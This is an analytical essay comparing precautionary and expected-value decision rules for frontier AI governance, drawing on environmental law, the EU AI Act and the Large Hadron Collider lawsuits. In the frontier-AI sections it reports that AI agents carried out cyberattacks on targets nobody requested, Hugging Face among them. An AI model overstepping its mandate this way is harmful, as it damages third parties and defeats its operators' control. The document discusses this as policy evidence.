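# Precautionary stewardship and expected-value optimization as templates for AI governance

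## Two ways to decide when a technology might do irreversible harm

Governments and companies sometimes have to decide whether to go ahead with a technology that could bring great benefit or do irreversible damage. They faced this decision with nuclear power and genetically modified crops in the twentieth century, and they face it now with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The decision is hard because they usually have to make it before anyone can reliably estimate the likelihood of that damage.

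Precautionary stewardship and expected-value optimization are two families of rules for deciding what to do when a technology might do irreversible harm. Precautionary stewardship comes from environmental law and conservation economics. A government that follows it acts against serious or irreversible harm before the science is certain, studies an activity's likely effects before approving it, keeps natural resources above the level below which they could not recover, and tries to leave later generations at least as well supplied as its own. Expected-value optimization comes from economics and, in the form most relevant to AI, from philosophers who study human extinction and the far future. Its followers estimate the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Stewardship is often the more cautious approach, but simple arithmetic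 shows that expected-value optimization can sometimes be more cautious.

### Risk, irreversibility and the far future

Decision theorists speak of risk when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes of an action and can put a probability on each, as an insurer can with house fires. Under deep uncertainty, the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes that matter. Nobody has a record of how often AI systems more capable than people go wrong, so any probability someone gives for this is a judgement rather than an observed frequency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds a worse position, ignorance, in which the decision-maker doesn't even know all the possible outcomes.

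A harm is irreversible when no later effort can restore what it destroyed. When harm is reversible, a regulator can allow an activity, watch what happens and correct mistakes. Because irreversible harm cannot be corrected afterward, Bobbert (2025) concludes in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective* that preventing it usually requires action before it occurs. Asbestos is the standard example. Decision-makers disregarded its suspected link to lung disease because there was no scientific proof, and by the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

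Waiting can do irreversible harm too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die during each year of delay who could have been cured.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying 50, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of 5. Under deep uncertainty, the probabilities used in this calculation are guesses.

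An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, as under a worldwide tyranny that never ended. Philosophers have not settled the exact definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether it should depend on how things actually turn out or on humanity's prospects at the time of the event, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, and what kind of probabilities the definition should use. If a rule puts avoiding existential catastrophe first, the answers determine which events it covers.

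Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in today's most important decisions. Longtermists usually argue that if humanity survives for a very long time, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. An event that ended humanity would prevent all those future lives as well as ending ours. Longtermists therefore assign an enormous negative value to existential catastrophe, and that value largely determines the results of their calculations.

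### Where the two templates come from

Conservation economists in the 1950s wanted a minimum standard for conserving any resource that people could deplete beyond recovery. Lawmakers took up related ideas in the 1970s. The United Nations issued its first declaration on the global environment at Stockholm in 1972, and West German environmental legislation from the same decade contained the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from which the precautionary principle arguably descends. In 1982 UN member states adopted the World Charter for Nature by 111 votes to one, with the United States against and 18 countries abstaining. It calls for populations of all life forms, wild and domesticated, to remain large enough to survive. The Rio Declaration of 1992 gave the precautionary principle its best-known wording, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against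 serious or irreversible damage.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three motives for the precautionary principle: regret over early warnings that authorities ignored, moral concern for the environment, human health and future generations, and the lack of an agreed rule for rational choice when probabilities are missing. People who share these motives still disagree about how strict the principle should be. The Rio wording only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Taleb, Read and colleagues go much further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They would forbid any action suspected of risking severe global harm to public health or the environment until there is scientific near-certainty that it is safe, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes it. They apply this rule to genetically modified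 organisms but treat nuclear energy more leniently, because they regard its possible harm as comparatively limited and better understood.

The literature on existential risk is younger, dating from about 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a first survey of the ways humanity might come to a premature end. In a later essay, "Astronomical Waste", he argued that people who want the greatest total well-being across all lives, and who will accept any gamble that raises the expected total, should put reducing existential risk before everything else. He then offered a rule of thumb, maxipok, for anyone acting out of impartial concern: maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Not all longtermists accept this rule. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* agrees that the far future matters most but rejects maxipok, arguing that many other interventions rival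 reducing existential risk in expected value.

### A choice between a safe option and a gamble

Suppose a government has two options. Option A yields 100 units of benefit for certain. Option B yields 200 with probability 0.99 and a loss of X with probability 0.01.

| Option | Outcome with probability 0.99 | Outcome with probability 0.01 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
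| B | 200 | −X | 198 − 0.01X |

B has the higher expected value if X is below 9,800, because 198 − 0.01X is then more than 100. If X is 1,000, B is worth 188 and the optimizer takes it, but if X is 50,000, B is worth −302 and the optimizer declines it.

Now suppose that the loss means ruin, which Taleb and colleagues describe as the total failure of a system. Someone who refuses any avoidable risk of ruin takes A, however large B's prize is. If that prize rises from 200 to 2 million, the optimizer will accept a possible loss of up to about 198 million. The case for refusing is easiest to see when the gamble is repeated, because ruin prevents any further gambles. If each gamble carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of ruin, the chance of being ruined within 69 gambles is about half.

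An optimizer can fairly answer that a proper calculation already includes this, because X should count everything that the later rounds would have brought. If the loss is an existential catastrophe and X includes the whole human future, X becomes astronomically large and expected value also favours A. With X at a thousand trillion, B beats A only if the probability of disaster is below about one in ten trillion. Many advocates of precaution would ignore a danger that remote, since they ask for a credible threat before they act. The optimizer is stricter here, because a harm too speculative for an environmental regulator to act on can dominate the expected-value calculation.

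The calculation can also favor B if A leaves humanity exposed to some other catastrophe that B would prevent. Both options then risk an astronomical loss, so the decision depends on which of two very small probabilities is larger, and there may be no good evidence about either.

### Limits of a rule about worst cases

The simplest formal version of precaution is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken alone, it gives silly results. In the example, someone using maximin picks A even if B's worst outcome is 99, giving up almost 99 units of expected value to avoid a 1% chance of ending up one unit worse off. A sensible rule against ruin needs a threshold that separates ruin from smaller losses.

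According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner reserves maximin for situations that meet four conditions: knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or extremely insecure; the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee; the options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes; and the threats are realistic.

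Options A and B as described fail the first condition because their odds are known exactly. The case for precaution is stronger when the odds are unknown. With X at 5,000, B has a higher expected value than A only if the probability of disaster is under about 1.9 per cent. If experts' estimates range from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, B's expected value ranges from about 195 down to −320, and the calculation can't rank the options until someone decides which experts to rely on. For AI, the second condition is probably the most contested, because a person with an incurable disease cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum, even if someone who already has a comfortable life may care little about them.

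Option A is also safe by construction, and real decisions often lack a safe option. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but the lake might also recover without it or die regardless. The chemical would certainly harm the land animals that drink there. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, adding the chemical has a worst case of −17, against −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing.

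Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The shortfall is at most 5 for adding the chemical but can reach 7 for doing nothing, because the chemical might have saved the lake, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson regards maximin as the truly precautionary rule, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. Telling someone to be careful therefore doesn't settle what to do about the lake, and the same problem arises wherever both action and inaction could do lasting damage.

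### Frontier AI late in 2026

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, has made the choice urgent. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* relays Anthropic's account of a model that designed quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, revising its designs without human input between rounds and in some cases beating published circuits by a factor of ten or more. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so development could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets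 nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* justifies both building more capable AI and limiting it by the same aim, that people should gain power from AI and stay in control. Outsiders have reason to be wary of such statements. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, about earlier calls for a slowdown, mentions suspicions that the companies want relief from a costly race, a comfortable cartel or a way to forestall outside regulation. The columnist supports slowing down anyway because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to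 contain.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also objects to the assumption, made in the A/B example, that the odds of disaster are fixed. He argues that people who ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks imagine a roll of "grim cosmic dice", when the odds depend on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. He rejects a full halt but wants a slower pace so that safety work can keep up.

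The example can accommodate Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. If X is 9,800, A and B tie at 100. If a delay for safety work cut the probability of disaster from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, B's expected value would rise to 190, and an optimizer should accept the delay if it lost no more than 90 units of value. If the work changed nothing, the delay would lose value without any benefit. Under the standard of Taleb and colleagues, the developer would have to prove that the technology was almost certainly safe before it went ahead.

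Invented numbers can help locate such disagreements, but they can't show how a rule works once courts, ministries, engineers and voters are involved. Each of the ten cases that follow therefore applies one rule to a real decision. Most come from environmental policy, where governments have had decades to try the rules, and include a nearly finished dam that threatened a small fish and a moratorium on a genetically modified aubergine. Others concern AI directly, including the decision of when to launch a superintelligence. The cases were chosen because each makes it easy to see how one rule works. They are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often a rule succeeds.

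## Rio Principle 15 and the European Union's AI Act

The Rio version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states are to take a precautionary approach to the environment "according to their capabilities", which lets poorer countries do less. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

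The European Union wrote the precautionary principle into its treaty in 1992, the year of the Rio Declaration, and later extended it from the environment to food and health. Some commentators see the EU's AI Act of 2024 as the latest application. Whether they are right depends on which version of the principle and which part of the Act they mean.

### The parts of Principle 15

A precautionary rule usually has a harm threshold, a knowledge threshold and a remedy. The harm threshold in Principle 15 is "serious or irreversible damage". Read literally, the "or" includes trivial but permanent damage, such as the loss of one old tree, so governments also have to consider the scale of the damage.

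Principle 15 allows states to act without full certainty, but it doesn't set a minimum level of evidence. A plausible mechanism might be enough, or an experiment on animals, or a survey of worried experts. Most disputes about precaution and AI are about how much evidence is enough, because there is plenty of argument about catastrophic AI and little direct evidence.

Principle 15 calls for "cost-effective" measures, which can mean two things. It may only require a government to choose the cheapest way of reaching a given level of protection. It may also require the protection to be worth its price, in which case the government still has to do much of the expected-value calculation, but without reliable probabilities. Either way the rule is weak, because a government can decline to act on the grounds that a measure costs too much without breaking it.

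### Wingspread and the burden of proof

In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners brought 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers, officials and activists to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". The harm doesn't have to be serious or irreversible, and the statement has no condition about cost. It puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponents instead of the public. The participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had injured them.

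The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody has tested whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If the regulator bears the burden, the developer can release the model unless the regulator has built a case against it. Under the Wingspread rule, the developer has to wait. Evidence about a new technology is nearly always thin at first, so who must supply it often determines whether the technology can be released.

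Proving that a product is safe is also harder than proving that it is dangerous, because one bad result can show danger, while even many good results cover only the conditions tested. Requiring complete proof of safety would stop almost everything, so a workable strong version of the principle needs a lower standard, such as the near-certainty that Taleb and colleagues ask for.

### From the treaty to the Pfizer ruling

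EU law's version of the precautionary principle falls between Rio's and Wingspread's. The treaty names the principle only once, in its article on the environment, and doesn't define it. *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's official law portal, EUR-Lex, places it in what is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained what the principle means in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).

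Under these guidelines, officials first identify a possible danger and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. They may invoke the principle only if the evaluation leaves the risk uncertain. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept, and they may choose to do nothing or only to fund research. Any measure they take must be proportionate, consistent with measures in similar fields and open to revision as the science develops. They must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and give public health more weight than money. The Commission rejects zero risk as a goal but accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

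The Commission notes that EU law puts the burden of proof on the makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, treating these products as dangerous until the makers show otherwise, but it declines to make this a general rule.

| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | European Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Effects that may breach the EU's chosen level of protection |
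| Evidence | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum | A threat, even if some causal links remain unproven | A possible danger, plus a scientific evaluation that leaves the risk uncertain |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent | On the producer for some products, otherwise case by case |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned | Officials compare acting with not acting |

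In 2002 an EU court had to decide how much evidence this middle position requires. Farmers fed their animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Danish scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance to people, which would make a related group of drugs that hospitals might one day need less effective. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the Danish data didn't justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, withdrew its authorization for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, the only company that made virginiamycin, sued.

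Pfizer lost on every claim, according to a case summary by UNEP (2002), the UN's environment programme. Segnana (2002) explains the court's reasoning in *The Precautionary Principle*. The authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but they could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". They could depart from their own committee's opinion if they gave reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The court regarded resistance as virtually irreversible and held that requiring the authorities to wait for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of the principle. It left politicians to decide what risk was acceptable because the committee's scientists had no democratic mandate.

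A ban on some class of frontier AI models would probably have to pass a similar test. An argument that a superintelligence might seize power would not be enough by itself. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is better evidence, but inferring a risk of human extinction from it still requires a large extrapolation. The Council also had to extrapolate from rats to hospital patients, but by then doctors had seen antibiotic resistance all over the world.

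### Precaution and product safety in the AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its original plan was to ban unacceptable practices, set requirements for high-risk systems, and impose transparency duties on certain other systems (reproduced in DATUREX, *Recital 26*, 2024). After ChatGPT was released, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks.

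The rules for high-risk systems are mostly ordinary product regulation, much like the rules the EU has applied to toys and lifts for decades. They cover AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery, and AI for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Before selling a system, the provider must manage its risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the rules. For many systems, the provider may do the conformity check itself. Some organizations that use high-risk AI must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. Having to show conformity before sale moves some of the burden of proof to the provider, but it only has to show that it followed the rules, which is easier than showing that its system is harmless.

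The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. These bans are precautionary in their remedy, because no authority has to prove that a particular system hurt anyone. But legislators adopted most of the bans mainly because they thought the practices violated people's rights, rather than because of scientific uncertainty, and further research would be unlikely to change their minds. Lawyers often call action against a known harm "prevention" and reserve "precaution" for uncertain harms, so in their terms the bans are largely preventive.

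Of the Act's rules, those for models with "systemic risk" fit Principle 15 best. Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* that a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that the model's features make the label wrong. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties begin before anyone has shown that the model caused harm, and the Act uses the amount of computation as a proxy for a danger that nobody can yet measure. The presumption goes beyond Rio by shifting part of the burden of proof to the developer, but the rules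 are far weaker than Wingspread because the developer does not need permission to release the model.

Legal scholars mostly describe the Act as a mixture. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call it a medley of product safety law and fundamental rights law that may provide too little of either. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* likewise describes a framework based largely on product safety and standardization, with some protection of rights, but considers it a significant change that the EU acted before harm occurred. According to *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act's tiers are meant to reconcile the precautionary principle with proportionality. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, goes further and traces the whole Act to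 the precautionary principle in the EU treaty. Its argument relies partly on a proposed directive on AI liability, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. AEI's description is fair for the general-purpose rules but overstates the caution in the rest of the Act.

*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the general-purpose category is inconsistent with a law that is supposed to match duties to risks. Carey agrees that a yes-or-no label abandons proportionality, and adds that "systemic risk" is mainly a stand-in for uncertainty. Someone who favours precaution can accept both points and still defend the general-purpose rules, because matching duties to risks requires estimates of risk, and precaution is for cases where good estimates don't exist.

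Carey's other complaint, that the Act leaves model developers to decide much of what systemic risk means in practice, is harder to answer. In the Pfizer case the court required scientific advice to meet standards of "excellence, independence and transparency", and a company's assessment of its own model is not independent. The Act provides for a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the panel depends heavily on what developers disclose.

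### The delay of 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One of the main changes, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Originally, all of the Act's rules were to apply by August 2027. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

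The legislators' reasons were administrative. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were several parts of the national supervisory systems, and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, so fewer systems will count as high-risk.

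The EU did not delay parts of the AI Act because of evidence that high-risk AI is safer than legislators had believed. The Commission's guidelines of 2000 tie the review of a precautionary measure to new scientific findings, so the delay would look like a retreat if it mainly affected precautionary measures, but it mainly affects the part of the Act that resembles ordinary product law. The EU also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, a harm that is already widespread. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how cautious the EU will be with frontier models.

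### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the precautionary principle "incoherent" and says it gives no usable advice, because it demands caution about a technology while overlooking the serious harm that regulating or refusing it can cause. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, applies his argument to AI. A regulator who holds back AI to prevent a disaster may also hold back vaccines that the same systems would have helped develop.

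Under Wingspread, a government that proposed to ban frontier AI would have to prove that the ban was harmless, because the ban could delay cures and is therefore itself an activity that threatens human health. No government can prove this, so the rule forbids both the technology and the ban. Rio avoids this result because it only removes one excuse for inaction, and Sunstein does not object to weak versions of that kind.

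He also offers a psychological explanation for why people overlook the contradiction. Most people feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, so they notice the damage a new product might do more readily than the benefits they would miss without it. Many also assume that natural things are safer than artificial ones, although some natural products, such as tobacco, are harmful. These biases may explain the principle's appeal, but people who have them can still be right about a particular danger.

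### Gardiner's conditions and frontier AI

Stephen Gardiner replies by restricting the principle to cases that meet his four conditions for maximin: probabilities are unreliable, decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the alternatives include unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Gardiner added the last condition to three from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought people would be right to use maximin if they had to choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it.

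Most of Sunstein's contradictions disappear under these restrictions. A ban on a pesticide may raise the price of food, but people in a rich country can live with that, so the ban's worst outcome is acceptable and only the pesticide triggers the principle. Where both options could end unacceptably, maximin cannot guarantee an acceptable outcome, so Gardiner's version doesn't apply and gives no advice, which is at least better than contradictory advice.

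Frontier AI easily meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but whether the threat is realistic is more controversial. Early in 2025, Ethics Unwrapped doubted that the evidence met a reasonable knowledge threshold. The incidents of 2026 have made loss of control over AI agents more plausible, though not necessarily on a scale that would threaten humanity.

Gardiner's case for using maximin requires that decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Here that minimum is a world that stops at the models it already has, so the gains are whatever more capable models would add. If Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases is right, those gains are enormous, so the condition isn't met and Gardiner's case for maximin fails.

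Amodei has a commercial interest in AI and may be too optimistic. If the additional benefits turn out to be modest, such as better office software, the condition holds for most people in rich countries. Gardiner designed his version for decisions without reliable probabilities of harm, but applying it here requires a forecast of benefits, which is about as uncertain. His conditions work better for narrow decisions. A developer that removes a model's ability to help design pathogens gives up very little that ordinary users want and avoids an outcome nobody could accept.

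### Steel's test of consistency

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers Sunstein without asking people to be indifferent to gains. He argues that a precaution must be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it, and efficient if it costs the least of the consistent precautions. The Commission uses "consistency" differently, to mean treating similar risks in similar ways.

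To use the test, a regulator sets the two thresholds and applies them to both the technology and the remedy. Suppose the rule calls for action against anything that has a scientifically plausible way of causing a global catastrophe. Training a far more capable AI may meet that description. A permanent worldwide ban might too if, for example, it could plausibly leave humanity without the means to stop a catastrophic pandemic. The regulator would then have to reject the ban under the same rule and look for another remedy. Requiring safety tests before training continues might be acceptable, since a delay of some months is much less likely to leave humanity without those means.

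Sunstein's contradiction thus becomes a way to sort remedies, but the test doesn't specify where a regulator should set the thresholds. If the knowledge threshold is low, someone can describe a plausible catastrophe resulting from nearly any policy, so almost no remedy passes. A high threshold may exclude AI catastrophe altogether. Steel's approach also requires applying the same standard to both sides, so a critic who dismisses AI takeover as speculation can't oppose regulation with an equally speculative claim that it would prevent a cure.

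### The case against precaution for AI

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues for "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new AI without prior approval. The study, published by the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, stresses the easily overlooked harms of refusing approval, such as lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs. Thierer also argues that people learn by trial and error, and he cites historians who blame regulation for stopping that learning in nuclear power and advanced aviation. He considers pauses futile because many countries would never agree to one while their rivals carried on. He adds that sweeping restrictions could even create existential risks by depriving society of technologies that would reduce other dangers.

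The argument from trial and error is convincing when people survive their errors and can correct them. It does not apply to a mistake that prevents further trials, which is the case precaution is meant for. Thierer's point about other countries is a stronger objection, because a precaution that only careful countries adopt may not reduce the danger. But that objection concerns what governments can achieve, and it would apply just as much to a ban based on an expected-value calculation. Thierer accepts that precaution may be necessary for particular uses with serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

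AEI's more technical objection is that the risk-management methods behind current AI laws developed around older "big data" systems and suit large language models poorly because these models work differently. AEI recommends regulating specific applications case by case.

That approach would suit a medical chatbot, whose dangers a health regulator can study, but it would do less about dangers that arise in the model itself. No rule for medicine or banking would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. If large language models are hard to assess with existing methods, their dangers are more uncertain, and uncertainty is the usual reason for precaution.

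### One release or the whole series

A regulator who accepts the principle and has set its thresholds must still decide what to apply it to. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has shown that what the principle requires can change with the scope of the decision, and Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, extends her argument to AI. Each new model may add too little risk to reach the threshold, while the combined risk of the series far exceeds it.

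Suppose a regulator acts against any activity with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new model has an independent 0.05 per cent chance of causing one. The combined chance is about 0.995 per cent after 20 releases, passes 1 per cent with the 21st, and is nearly 5 per cent after 100. Because each model is well below the limit, the regulator would approve all of them if it assessed them separately and would intervene only if it assessed their combined risk.

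The regulator cannot simply keep a running total and stop at the twenty-first model, because real thresholds are vague and nobody knows the risk of each release to a twentieth of a percentage point. One more model never seems to cross the threshold. Vredenburgh thinks that at the scope of a single release the principle would probably even favour going ahead, because the benefit is significant and the added risk is tiny. The regulator also cannot look for a choice that the principle recommends at every scope, because it recommends different things at different scopes.

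EU law may make this worse. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials should treat comparable situations alike, so a company whose model they refused could point to a nearly identical one they allowed the month before. The AI Act also compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so as those models improve, a capability that once stood out no longer does. The fixed threshold for computation partly corrects for this, but the developer's duties still apply to one model at a time.

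The Pfizer case shows that lawmakers can choose a wider scope. Antibiotic resistance is also a cumulative risk, and one farmer's use of virginiamycin would hardly have mattered. The Council considered the drug's use as a feed additive across the whole EU and banned that use. A legislature could likewise treat frontier models as a class, or set a total risk budget in advance for all developers to share. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose such a wide scope, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

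She was responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on dangerous AI. She agrees but is uncomfortable relying on an accident. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using its victims as a mere means. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change policy without ending everything.

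Some dangers of AI may give no visible warning. Vredenburgh compares them with the years before a banking crisis, when banks hold less and less cash in reserve but can still borrow from one another when they run short. Nothing fails visibly until reserves are so low that a single shock brings down many banks at once. Since the financial crisis, an important part of central banks' work has been stress testing, which checks how banks would cope with sudden losses. Vredenburgh suggests that governments develop similar tests for societies that are coming to depend on AI in many places at once.

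## The Large Hadron Collider lawsuits and impact assessment for AI

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which they thought might destroy the Earth. The LHC is a ring of magnets 27 kilometres around, under the border between France and Switzerland, in which beams of particles collide at almost the speed of light. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had built it and was about to switch it on.

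Sancho and Wagner feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that a hypothetical particle called a magnetic monopole might set off a runaway reaction. Their more modest legal argument was that nobody had written the environmental study required by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969. The act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions beforehand, and the United States had helped to pay for the LHC.

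### How the courts disposed of the case

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit because the American share in the project was too small to be a "major Federal action" under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 per cent, and was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. The court also held that the European precautionary principle, which the plaintiffs had cited, had no force in American law. Judge Helen Gillmor accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned people other than physicists, but she did not think Congress had passed NEPA so that federal courts could hold that debate.

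Wagner appealed and lost on different grounds. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that he had no standing to sue. To have standing, he had to show a credible threat of injury, a causal link to the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling in his favour would help. The judges called his fear speculative. They added that the destruction of the Earth would not be attributable to the US government's failure to write an environmental impact statement, and that CERN, which had not been properly served with the lawsuit, would keep operating the collider whatever they decided.

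Neither court examined whether a black hole could form or grow. Johnson (2009) points out in *The Black Hole Case* that even a victory would have achieved little, because NEPA would only have required a pause while officials wrote an environmental impact statement. A Swiss court dismissed another suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures and gave no reasons in its short email.

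German courts engaged more with the science. A German citizen living in Zurich wanted her government to use its influence at CERN to keep the collider's energy at levels that older machines had reached. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) found her complaint inadmissible because she had not made a coherent case that the danger existed. It held that courts cannot settle a scientific controversy and may only check whether the government has considered all tenable scientific knowledge. In 2012 a higher administrative court in Münster also rejected her claims, finding no evidence to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012).

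The Constitutional Court nevertheless set a demanding standard. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and current science must practically exclude a disaster of apocalyptic size. If experts cannot fully rule one out, the state must take precautions and refrain from taking part in the activity. The collider passed because most physicists who had studied the disaster scenarios considered them refuted, and the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved them. A state-funded project to build superintelligence would have more trouble passing, because some people who build frontier AI say publicly that its risks will never be zero.

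### The steps of an impact assessment

An environmental impact statement of the kind Sancho and Wagner wanted comes at the end of a fixed procedure, which many countries have copied from the United States. The procedure starts with a trigger, which in NEPA is a major federal action that significantly affects the environment. If the agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it writes a shorter environmental assessment and can stop there if it finds no significant impact. By one official estimate from 2014, fewer than 1 per cent of NEPA reviews led to a full statement.

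For a full statement, the agency first asks other agencies and the public which effects and alternatives to study, a step called scoping. Its draft then compares the proposal with those alternatives, including doing nothing, and covers cumulative effects and ways to reduce harm. Under the rules in force until 2025, the public commented on the draft, and the agency had to answer the comments in its final version. The agency could make its decision only after that, and it had to publish its reasons.

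Comparing alternatives is probably the most useful step, because it turns a yes-or-no question into a choice among options. An impact statement on the collider could have compared running it at full power with running it at a lower energy, or with waiting while astronomers gathered more evidence. For a frontier AI model, the alternatives might include a smaller model, longer testing, or release to a limited group.

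However, the agency may still choose the most harmful option if it has described the harm honestly. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that NEPA requires agencies to make informed decisions but does not prohibit unwise ones.

The Ninth Circuit applied that standard to another unlikely catastrophe in 2012. The Department of Energy had planned a laboratory for dangerous pathogens at Livermore, California, and concluded in a short assessment that the terrorist threat was not a significant impact. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), the court found that the department had taken the necessary "hard look" at a direct attack on the building and had dealt adequately with the possible theft and release of a pathogen. The judges reviewed the department's reasoning without making their own estimate.

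### Worst-case analysis and its repeal

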